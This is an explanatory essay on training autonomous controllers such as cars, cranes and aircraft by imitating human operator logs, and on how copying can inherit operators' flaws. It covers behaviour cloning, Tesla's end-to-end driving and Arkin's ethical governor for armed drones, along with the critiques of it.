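# Training autonomous controllers on human operators' records, and the risk of copying their flaws

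## How a controller is learned from an operator's log, and the two ways it can fall short

An autonomous controller is a program that runs a machine, such as a car, a crane or an aircraft, with no person at the controls. Engineers can write the program's rules by hand, or they can use imitation learning, which trains the program on records of people doing the same work. These records, called operator logs, list in time order what the machine sensed and what its human operator did.

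Much of the evidence comes from driving. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla replaced the hand-written driving commands in its Full Self-Driving software, starting with version 12, with one neural network that turns camera images into control of the car. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes experiments in which more driving data and computing power improved both simulated driving and the prediction of recorded driving. But a log contains the operators' mistakes, bad habits and broken rules along with their skill, and a controller that reproduces the log may reproduce all of these.

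### From a driver's log to a steering policy

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe a simple case from the chipmaker NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and continuously recorded the driver's steering angle from the car's internal data network. They asked drivers to stay fully attentive but "otherwise drive as they usually do". By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra frames of curves so that the neural network would not become biased towards driving straight.

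Each frame, paired with the driver's steering command, became one training example. The frame stands for the *state*, the situation the controller must respond to, and the steering command is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, here a neural network with about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The *horizon*, written $H$, is the number of decisions in one run of a task. NVIDIA's system processed 30 frames per second, so a ten-minute drive has a horizon of about 18,000.

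Training a policy to predict the operator's recorded action in each recorded state is called *behavior cloning*. For a continuous action like steering, the usual objective is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j - \mu_\theta(s_j)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of state-action pairs in the log, $a_j$ is what the operator did in state $s_j$, and $\mu_\theta(s_j)$ is what the network would do there with parameters $\theta$. In words: find the parameters that make the average squared gap between the network's command and the driver's as small as possible. The training program nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats. Where the actions come from a short list (brake, hold, accelerate), the network outputs a probability for each, and the objective becomes the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$, which is large when the network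 gives a low probability to what the operator did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives both forms.

A car trained only on the drivers' own frames slowly drifts off the road, because attentive drivers seldom show how to recover from a bad position. NVIDIA's engineers therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the car then steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns.

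The objective, though, measures only how well the policy agrees with the driver on the states in the log, not how well it drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, states that low prediction error is necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Judging the driving itself requires a *reward*, a number attached to each decision. The score of the policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is the expected total reward over the $H$ decisions of a run.

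Behavior cloning uses no reward in training, and NVIDIA's team used a score only to test the network. In simulation, they recorded an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a meter from the lane center, counted each one as six seconds, and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy". Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90 percent. Because drivers do not always keep to the lane center, the team marked it by hand, so the test compared the network with where a car should be rather than with the drivers it had learned from.

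### Operator shortfall and copying shortfall

Those are two different yardsticks, and a little algebra separates them. Write $J^\ast$ for the score that meets the standard, $J(\pi_{op})$ for the operator's score and $J(\hat\pi)$ for the score of the learned policy. What a passenger or a regulator cares about is $J^\ast - J(\hat\pi)$. Subtract the operator's score and add it back:

$$J^\ast - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{\big(J^\ast - J(\pi_{op})\big)}_{\text{operator shortfall}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(J(\pi_{op}) - J(\hat\pi)\big)}_{\text{copying shortfall}}$$

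*Operator shortfall* is how much worse the operator performs than the standard, and *copying shortfall* is how much worse the learned controller performs than the operator. Their sum is how much worse the controller performs than the standard. This holds for any standard, provided all three scores use the same reward on the same tasks. Either shortfall can be negative; copying shortfall, for instance, is negative when the controller outperforms the operator.

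Suppose a site rule requires a crane operator to let the load stop swinging before lowering it. A run consists of 100 lifts and earns one point for each lift that follows the rule, so the standard is 100. The operator waits on 70 lifts but not on the other 30. A perfect copy also scores 70, so its copying shortfall is zero, but it still misses the standard by 30. A less accurate copy might score 65, for a total shortfall of 35, with 30 points lost by copying the operator's mistakes and 5 by copying imperfectly. Imitating this operator better, with more logs or a larger network, can recover the 5 points but not the 30.

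Mathematical guarantees for imitation concern the copying shortfall, which is the expert's score minus the learner's. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove upper bounds on this shortfall. The bounds shrink as the number of logged runs grows, provided the policies available to the learner include the expert's own. How they depend on the horizon, or length of a run, is disputed. The paper states that the expert "is an arbitrary policy, and is not assumed to be optimal", so the theorems also apply when the expert is a crane operator who lowers swinging loads.

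Santana instead describes behavior cloning as a method that assumes the expert acts optimally. The two accounts are compatible, because the guarantee that a learner will match its operator doesn't depend on that assumption. The assumption is needed only to expect that the learner will perform well. Santana also acknowledges that demonstrators often act suboptimally, overshooting turns and hesitating, and that even perfect imitation of them can degrade performance.

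We can put real numbers into the identity using NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that scores a planned four-second path in recorded traffic scenes. *MORE* (2026) describes the original version of the score, which multiplies a collision term and a staying-on-the-road term by a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). The maximum score is 100. The results below are from *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

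| | Total score | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| TransFuser, trained on human driving | 84.0 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues' planner, no human demonstrations | 95.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 92.2 | 96.9 |

Against a standard of 100, TransFuser, an older planner, has a total shortfall of 16.0. Copying shortfall accounts for 10.8 of this, about twice the 5.2 from operator shortfall. Newer planners have nearly closed the gap to the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes one that uses cameras, although its training used the benchmark's own scoring weights and so went beyond copying.

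The human's missing 5.2 points come almost entirely from progress, where a 12.5-point deficit carries a weight of 5 out of 12. The benchmark measures progress against a rule-based planner's estimate of how far a car could safely have gone. The recorded drivers' "flaw" is therefore that they drove more slowly than the planner estimated they safely could. Anyone who thinks the drivers were right to hold back would choose another standard, and most of the operator shortfall would disappear.

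Xiong and colleagues built their planner from a policy that learned by trial and error, without human driving to copy, in a simulator where copies of itself drove all the other cars. The planner's total shortfall is 4.5, compared with 5.2 for a perfect copy of the human. Its advantage comes from progress, but it does worse than the human on time to collision, so a cautious passenger might reasonably prefer the human.

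A benchmark's designers can also exclude part of the operator shortfall from the score. The second version of NAVSIM, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), ignores the penalty for a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. This is sensible because some apparent violations are labeling errors and others are justified, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. *DriveWLA* (2026) describes the same filter in the corrected official evaluator. But the filter also removes the penalty when a planner repeats a driver's real offense in the same scene.

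### Slips, shared habits and violations

Operator shortfall includes departures from the standard that have little in common. A *slip* is an unintended error that varies at random between occasions and operators. Wandering within a lane is a mild example. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the 2016 work, reports that its drivers strayed from the lane center with a standard deviation that was typically 20 centimeters.

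The same team scored lane-keeping "precision" as 100 minus the root-mean-square distance from the center in centimeters. Human drivers typically got 66 and the network about 80, though the team could measure the network only in simulation. In the terms above, a total shortfall of 20 is an operator shortfall of 34 plus a copying shortfall of −14. The network could beat the drivers because, by then, Bojarski and colleagues no longer trained it on the drivers' paths. They trained it on lane centerlines that human labelers had marked, a standard from outside the log. (They had switched because networks trained on the drivers' paths had learned to exploit distortions in the artificially shifted images, and drove poorly on real roads.)

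A *shared habit* is a departure that most operators make in the same way. According to InsideEVs, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said during a demonstration of version 12 that only 0.5 percent of humans stop at stop signs, citing data the company had analyzed. Tesla has published no method for the figure, which must depend heavily on what counts as stopping. Still, if rolling through is anywhere near that common, a faithful clone will roll through too. Elon Musk said at the same demonstration that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

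Regulators had already shown that they would not accept a driving behavior just because human drivers commonly do it. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, according to its *Important Safety Recall* notice. Tesla had programmed this behavior deliberately; the software had not learned it from logs. Tesla decided to disable the feature in January 2022, after two meetings with the US road-safety regulator. The company knew of no crashes linked to it, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022).

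A *violation* is a knowing breach of a rule. For example, a delivery driver who is running late sees the light turn red, judges the crossing to be clear and drives through. Violations differ from slips in that the operator had the skill to comply and chose not to. They may be more frequent under stress.

Some cases are hard to categorize. If a car crosses a stop line at three miles per hour, the driver may have misjudged the braking, may have never stopped fully at that corner, or may have checked for police first. The speed trace could be identical in all three cases.

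### What a log leaves out

Those drivers differ in what they knew and intended, which logs seldom record. Santana notes that recording a person at the controls yields state-action pairs but no access to the person's decision-making. NVIDIA's team labeled its 2016 data with road type, weather and the driver's activity, such as staying in a lane or turning. Such labels do not show whether the driver had slept badly, was afraid of the truck behind, or was following a dispatcher's orders. The engineers had asked drivers to pay full attention, but steering angles alone cannot confirm that they did.

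Sensors also miss part of the physical situation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. Another of its examples is a robot gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record contains that outcome but not its cause, which might be a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or late execution.

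This matters for cloning in a way that more data does not repair. Let $u$ stand for everything that moved the operator but is missing from the log. The operator acts according to $\pi_{op}(a \mid s, u)$, while the learner sees only $s$ and $a$. The best it can do is reproduce the average:

$$\pi_{clone}(a \mid s) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,\pi_{op}(a \mid s, u)$$

Suppose that at an amber light, 90 percent of the logged drivers were unhurried and braked 95 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent were late and braked 20 percent of the time. A perfect clone brakes with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. It drives on one time in eight, partly because some of the logged drivers were late, even though the clone itself has no reason to hurry.

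Engineers and researchers have three broad ways to deal with records like these. The first is to copy the operators, because their logs hold skill that nobody has managed to write down and that is worth the flaws that come with it. The second is to replace the operators' judgment with written rules, because people can inspect, debate and change rules before the machine moves. The third is to copy first and correct afterwards, taking the basic skill from the logs and the standard for good performance from another source.

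## The case for copying operators: skill that cannot be written down

People who favor copying operators start from the common observation that skilled workers often can't explain how they do their work. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) contrasts the pilot of a 747, who lowers the flaps and has time to plan while waiting several seconds for the effect, with a fighter pilot, who has to react faster than conscious thought allows. Sammut, a computer scientist who helped develop behavior cloning in the early 1990s, calls the fighter pilot's skill "sub-cognitive". Such a pilot knows the goal but cannot state the procedure, so instead of asking for it, engineers do better to record what the pilot does and work out the procedure from that.

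Sammut's industrial example is the container crane, which carries its load on a swinging rope. Beginners move the trolley slowly and wait for the swinging to die down. An experienced operator slows the trolley, lets the load swing ahead, then speeds up to catch it just above the target. Some operators are much better at this than others and, according to Sammut, better than the automated systems of the time, so a port that could copy its best operator would load ships faster.

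### Two students and a simulated pole

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes an attempt to write such a skill down. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart started two meters from the middle of a short track, and the student had to bring it to the middle and hold it there for two seconds without letting the pole fall. The student could only push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The students did not know they were controlling a cart and pole. They saw only four bars on a screen, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. They had 150 trials, run at an eighth of real speed.

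Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to program their skill into a computer. They examined their own decisions and wrote programs, typically about 30 lines long, which they tested on the simulator and revised. After about a week, they still had no program that could do the task. The last one brought the cart to the center but dropped the pole while trying to slow down. "Some of our control decisions are reflex", they wrote in their report. They had also relied on how long a reading had been moving in one direction, but their program received only the current values.

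One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later recorded himself controlling the cart and gave the recordings to a machine-learning program. The program produced regression trees, which are branching series of yes/no tests on the readings, with a formula for the force at the end of each branch. Several of these trees controlled the cart successfully, and they were typically much shorter than the programs he had written by hand.

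The comparison isn't quite fair to hand-programming. By the time Zalar recorded his traces, he knew what the system was and could watch an animation of it. He also took special care to demonstrate cleanly, as if for a pupil. Bratko reports no second attempt to write the rules by hand under those easier conditions.

Nor is the task itself hard to write down. Control theory supplies a rule that fits on one line:

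$$F = 10\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3 \theta + k_4 \dot{\theta}\big)$$

Here $F$ is the push in newtons, $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the cart's position and speed, $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the pole's angle and rate of rotation, and the four constants come from the equations of motion. A computer that applies this rule 50 times a second completes the task. The students had no equations, only their own way of doing the task, which they could not write down.

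Zalar's first clones did not capture his technique either. The tree that Bratko examined reversed the push about five times as often as Zalar did, and its motion looked more like the textbook controller's than like his. Bratko therefore tried again with cruder data. He replaced each number with its sign (positive, zero or negative), added the previous push as an input, and got a tree simple enough to read. For example, it keeps pushing left while the pole is rotating left. These rules make the pole rock back and forth about the vertical, and lopsided rocking makes the cart drift to one side. Zalar apparently steered the cart this way.

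Bratko had to find the exact switching angles partly by experiment, so this controller did not come entirely from the log. It was far from optimal, but it still worked well when he changed the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole. It is perhaps a better example for advocates of copying than the trees that merely worked, because it made explicit a strategy that a week of introspection had not produced.

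Crane operators had the same trouble explaining what they did. Bratko and Tanja Urbančič asked people who had mastered a simulated crane to describe their skill for a novice or a programmer, and no program based on the descriptions succeeded. One operator said to change the force "a little before the next minimum" of an oscillating reading, but did not say how to tell that a minimum was coming. In the same project, six volunteers learned with a picture of the crane and six with only instrument readings, not knowing that the system was a crane. Both groups did equally well. Sammut takes this as evidence that the operators were not reasoning from a mental model of the machine, since having such a model gave no advantage.

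### Turning flight logs into an autopilot

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) extended the method from balancing a pole, a single short maneuver, to a whole flight. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, following a fixed plan with seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back to the left, line up with the runway, descend, and land. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator recorded the aircraft's position, speed and angles along with the control settings. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, and the full log held about 90,000.

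Each record needed a correction for reaction time. People take at least a second to respond to a sudden event in flight, so a pilot moves the stick in response to an earlier situation. The simulator therefore stored recent states and paired each action $a_t$ with an earlier state $s_{t-d}$, where $d$ was a guess at the delay. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, point out that there is no way to know what the pilot was responding to, and that pilots often prepare a response before the event.

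The team also filtered the log of stick movements to keep only the steady positions and the extremes, so that the passing values would not outnumber them. To bank left, for example, a pilot pushes the stick over for a moment and then centers it, and the log records every position in between.

The team trained a separate autopilot for each pilot because their styles differed. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another by raising and lowering the nose, so combining their records would produce contradictory examples. For each of the flight's seven stages, a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevators (which pitch the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. Each pilot's autopilot therefore had 28 trees.

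The trees are easy to read. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off was to pull back hard once the aircraft was moving and to level the stick when the nose had risen 4 degrees. Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own figure. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled the nose up harder as the bank steepened. Nothing in the program connected the two trees, but together they made a coordinated turn.

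Sammut acknowledges, though, that the rules do not always match human intuition. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft must climb, and uses the throttle or the angle of the nose to make it do so. The trees map instrument readings directly to control settings, without an intermediate goal such as climbing.

These researchers argued for copying operators, but they still wrote parts of the autopilots themselves instead of learning them from the log. The team wrote the seven stages into the flight plan, told the pilots about them, and wrote the code that switched from one stage's trees to the next. Sammut regards this as the right division of labor because operators can usually state their goals and the order in which they pursue them. Engineers can program that part by hand and leave the fast reactions to the learning program.

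### Clones that outperform their operators

Early clones often did not reproduce the slips in their operators' logs. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie first noticed in 1990, on the pole-balancing task, that a clone could perform better than the person it had copied. Researchers call this the *clean-up effect*, and Sammut and colleagues saw it again in flight. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, report that their autopilots for a simulated F-16 controlled the aircraft more tightly than the human whose records had produced them.

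Bain and Sammut suggest that pruning is responsible. A flight log contains many stray actions, such as inconsistent stick movements and corrections after a lapse of attention. A decision tree that fits all of them needs many extra branches, and pruning removes branches based on few examples.

Suppose a log holds 200 moments in a left turn when the aircraft was already banked far enough. The pilot left the stick centered in 190 of them and nudged it in the other 10 after looking away. A decision tree that fits every case might separate those 10 with an accidental test, such as whether the airspeed was between 141 and 143 knots. The autopilot would then nudge the stick whenever its speed passed through that range. Pruning the tree removes the test, so the autopilot keeps the stick centered.

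Pruning may be only part of the explanation. Sammut and colleagues pruned each tree harder and harder until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest tree that still worked. They therefore chose the final version partly for how well it flew in the simulator, as well as for how closely it matched the pilot.

Camacho and Brazdil (2001) measured the effect in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*. One of them flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, using instruments alone, and they trained clones on half of the flights. The table shows the average distance from the target values on the other half, for the pilot and for clones built with two tree-building programs, C4.5 and CART.

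| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Clone built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The CART clone held all three values more closely than the pilot did, and the C4.5 clone did so for two of them. The CART clone's copying shortfall in the earlier identity is therefore negative on every measure.

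Camacho and Brazdil went beyond plain behavior cloning by giving the clones the target values as inputs. One tree determined whether the aircraft was far enough off target to need a correction, and another set the size of the correction. So the clones learned from the log how this pilot corrected an error, but the experimenters defined what counted as an error. The measures also reward steadiness, where a pruned tree has the greatest advantage over a tired or distracted person. The learner would treat a habit that the pilot repeated on every flight as part of the skill, and pruning would leave it in.

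Sammut also describes an experiment by Kerr and Kibira, who recorded how a skilled scheduler at a telephone factory assigned workers to production-line stations in a simulation of the plant. They trained decision trees on 200 shifts and tested the resulting clone on 25 more, with random disruptions. The clone achieved significantly better throughput than a scheduler built with traditional optimization techniques and did at least as well as the human. Of these early experiments, this one bears most directly on whether to copy people or engineer a solution from first principles, though it too took place in simulation.

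### Brittle clones

Bratko's summary of the field by 1997 describes more limited success than the flight results might suggest. Standard learning programs had produced successful clones for poles, aircraft, cranes and a metal-cutting process, and researchers had "occasionally" observed the clean-up effect in all of these domains. But nobody could guarantee that a given log would yield a working clone, and the clones that did work typically coped badly with changes in the task. Most of them also gave little insight into the operator's strategy, although researchers had built them partly to gain that insight.

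Camacho and Brazdil ran into the same problem with a third kind of clone, which used linear equations to set the controls. It predicted the pilot's recorded actions about as well as the CART clone did, but it could not complete all 90 flights. They blame the equations, which could produce very large control movements when the aircraft strayed beyond the conditions in the log.

Bain and Sammut write that a clone can "fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of its training data, because it has only a list of reactions and no representation of how an action serves a goal. Part of the trouble is that a pilot in still air has nothing more to do after reaching the right altitude and heading, so the log contains few examples of recovery. In 1994, Arentz had pilots fly in a simulator with random turbulence, and the resulting clones handled varied conditions much better. NVIDIA's engineers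 later used shifted camera images for the same purpose.

Defenders of copying can accept all of this. They argue that the controllers are brittle because three pilots and 90 flights are too few, and that the remedy is a log covering far more situations.

### From flight simulators to Tesla's fleet

Tesla has tried that remedy on the largest scale. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, quoted in Greenspun (2023), Tesla's engineers had written hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply rules such as stopping at red lights and staying between lane markings. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that they now determined the car's path "by also relying on a neural network" trained on millions of examples of human driving. The network supplemented the rules at first, but Tesla later replaced the rules altogether, first for city streets and then, according to Fortune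 (2025), for the remaining driving at the end of September 2024.

By early 2023 the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The team found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips and became really good after about a million and a half, more than volunteers in a flight simulator could have supplied.

Shroff told Isaacson that Tesla's network would not merely match the average driver, because Tesla trained it only on data from customers who had handled a situation well. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

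In Isaacson's account, the labelers graded clips rather than drivers, although The Robot Report summarizes the process as Tesla identifying "the best drivers". The training set could therefore include a careless driver's good minute and leave out a careful driver's bad one. The method still imitates human drivers' steering and braking, but the labelers add their own standard by grading the clips. They judge as a passenger would, and passengers may not notice or mind if a smooth, considerate five-star driver goes a few miles per hour over the limit.

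The labelers have since shifted from grading human drivers towards grading the software's own driving. Carrier Management (2026) reported in May that hundreds of workers in a Utah office review video from cars running Full Self-Driving, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Their labels help to correct the controller.

Companies also film factory workers to train robots. A robot that learns from this video imitates people, but the video is not an operator log in the strict sense because it records hand movements rather than motor commands. Engineers have to estimate each hand's path from the images and convert it into motions for a gripper with different joints. They can avoid that step if a person steers the robot by remote control while the robot records the commands.

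Ukraine has opened combat footage to AI developers. To copy how drone pilots fly, developers would also need the pilots' stick movements, matched in time with the video. If the footage comes only with labels marking vehicles and positions, a network trained on it learns to recognize those things as the labelers did, but learns nothing about how to fly.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has extended the argument for copying from reflexes to judgment. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla used to build its software from separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". In a transcript from CEO Interviews, he gives the example of a car that is approaching an obstacle and can either keep its speed and brake late or brake early for a smoother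 ride. Teslarati reports that he also cites the choices of whether to drive around a puddle and whether to enter an empty oncoming lane briefly. Few people could say how much delay they would accept for a more comfortable ride, but drivers make that trade on every trip, and a network can learn the typical trade from what they do. Elluswamy concludes that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with those of humans.

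That conclusion needs more support than the argument about reflexes does. A pilot's stick movements are the skill, so a good record of them captures it, but a driver's conduct is weaker evidence of the driver's values. Elluswamy himself says that nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, and a driver who does so may still want everyone else to stop.

Like Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities. The term "end-to-end" describes the software's structure and does not imply that the network learned by copying, though training usually starts with human driving. Without separate modules, these companies lose the easier debugging that Elluswamy mentioned. Waymo began in 2009 with many specialized models and has gradually moved to fewer and larger ones, but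 it declined to go as far. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company tried the same tools and concluded that they did not provide enough safety guarantees.

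## The case for written rules in place of operators' judgment

People who favor written rules agree that operators' skills are worth recording. They object to controllers learning their standard of conduct from the same records, because a log shows what operators did, not what they should have done. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made this argument about soldiers, whose lapses under pressure can kill civilians.

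### Arkin's argument from soldiers' conduct

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin starts from the premise that soldiers break the laws of war often enough for surveys to measure it. In one survey from Iraq, about 10 percent of US soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. He attributes such violations to soldiers' circumstances rather than bad character. Troops may want revenge after heavy losses, or have weak leaders, unclear orders or too little experience. He considers it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law in such conditions, even after training.

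Arkin next argues that a machine need not share the causes of this misconduct. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may fire first, because waiting could be fatal. A commander can order a robot to hold fire and accept that the army may lose it. Engineers can also build the robot without fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

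Engineers can make the machine obey explicit constraints. Arkin would take these from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. He calls the human record an "unfortunate low bar" (Arkin, 2015) and concludes that armed machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, though never perfectly.

This argument rejects human conduct as the standard, so it also counts against training a weapon on soldiers' logs. Arkin believes that the operator shortfall is large, and even a perfect copy would inherit all of it. He writes that motives such as revenge are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts", which was a fair description of programs that engineers wrote by hand. But a clone can repeat what angry soldiers did without being angry, just as the clone at the amber light sometimes drove on without being late. Bellaby (2021) similarly argues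 in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that data carry the biases of the community that produced them, and that a machine trained on the data makes those biases look neutral.

Self-protection does not explain all the civilian deaths that Arkin discusses. He cites news reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he notes that some crews fly from as far away as Nevada. Those crews were not protecting their own lives. He suggests that distance numbs people to killing, which is a different problem from fear. Taking the operator out of danger is therefore not enough, and the argument depends largely on the explicit constraints.

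### How the ethical governor blocks an attack

In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan designed a program to apply such constraints. They called it an *ethical governor*, after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and checks every proposal to use lethal force.

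The governor stores two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions describe when the machine must not attack, and obligations describe when its orders require an attack. Each constraint includes a logical formula, a plain-language description and its source. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term storage, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules for a particular mission go into short-term storage.

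When the software proposes an attack $a$, the governor turns the sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements and uses them to evaluate every active constraint. If $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the prohibitions and $o_1,\dots,o_n$ the obligations, the test is

$$\text{permit}(a)\iff \neg\big(f_1(a)\lor\dots\lor f_m(a)\big)\;\land\;\big(o_1(a)\lor\dots\lor o_n(a)\big)$$

The machine may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation in its orders requires the attack. If a proposed attack passes this test, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least collateral damage, then checks that damage against a limit. If the proposal fails at any stage, the governor cancels the attack, reports the reason to the planning software and alerts the operator.

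In one of the designers' test cases, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. Its control software proposes to attack them. The governor produces four statements: the target is inside the zone, the drone has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. One stored prohibition has the form "target identified AND target near cultural landmark". Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the attack without going on to weigh the target's military value, and the drone continues its mission.

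The team demonstrated the prototype in a simulator called MissionLab, using an armed drone whose control software always proposed attacking any enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team had invented the weapon data and damage limits for the demonstration. The tests show that the program applies the rules as written, but not that it would behave better than soldiers, since no soldiers faced the same scenarios.

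### "Combatant" and "proportionate"

The designers also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. If its perception software mistook a wedding party for enemy troops, and no landmark stood nearby, the attack could pass every check. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from systems nobody had yet developed. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wanted a ban on weapons that select human targets by themselves.

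Arkin largely concedes the point about perception. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the work "baby-steps" and lists target identification among the profound problems still to solve, but he sees no fundamental scientific barrier. Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors might be able to detect that something was human but not much else. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, which favors Arkin's view.

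Better cameras are less help in answering Sharkey's other objection, that programmers have no adequate definition of a civilian to encode. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gives cases that an obvious rule would get wrong. In many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honor, so an armed man is not necessarily a combatant. An unconscious, badly wounded soldier is not a legitimate target but may look just like a soldier lying in ambush. Sparrow thought a computer would need human-level general intelligence to make such distinctions.

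"Proportionate" is harder still. Sharkey says the easy problem is choosing the least harmful weapon once someone has decided to strike. In his example, software might reduce the deaths at a nearby school from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies a strike at all.

The governor's search through weapons and release positions deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, the designers used a table that sets how much collateral damage is allowed at each level of a target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. At level 2, for example, low damage is allowed but medium damage is forbidden. A person must still decide that this convoy is a 2 and that a taxi full of passengers counts as low damage. The table moves that judgment from a soldier under fire to a planner with time to think, which may well improve it, although the planner cannot see the actual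 scene.

Bellaby, who teaches politics at Sheffield, argues that a machine run entirely by prescriptive rules would need programmers who could foresee every situation. If they let it generalize from examples instead, they no longer know what it will do in situations the examples don't cover. He also points out that philosophers' theories of ethics give different instructions, so somebody has to choose one. Arkin avoids part of this difficulty by encoding existing law instead of a theory of ethics. Bellaby replies that the law is not detailed enough, because it mostly limits what soldiers may do and leaves them to judge the threat.

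Arkin replies mainly by narrowing the task. He relies on what he calls *bounded morality*, in which a system follows moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. In 2015 he suggested missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. He would use these systems alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, not against insurgents, so that the machines would meet fewer civilians.

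Sparrow accepts a good deal of this. Submarines rarely carry civilians, and tanks and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. He writes that it "simply looks false" to claim that machines could never tell military from civilian targets in such settings. He still expects machines to have trouble recognizing an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight, and he doubts that they could lawfully fight infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. His concession therefore applies better to submarines than to Arkin's example of clearing rooms.

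Another way to handle a word like "combatant" is to train a network on images that people have labeled. The written prohibition would still be open to inspection, but the network would have learned when to apply it from the labelers, including their mistakes, so the system would again depend on human judgment.

### Whether human failure favors the machine

Sharkey argues that even if soldiers behave as badly as Arkin says, a robot would not necessarily behave better. A Pentagon official once praised robots because they do not get hungry or afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Being unable to feel fear removes one cause of unlawful killing, but it doesn't help a machine recognize a civilian. Sharkey would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and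 monitoring.

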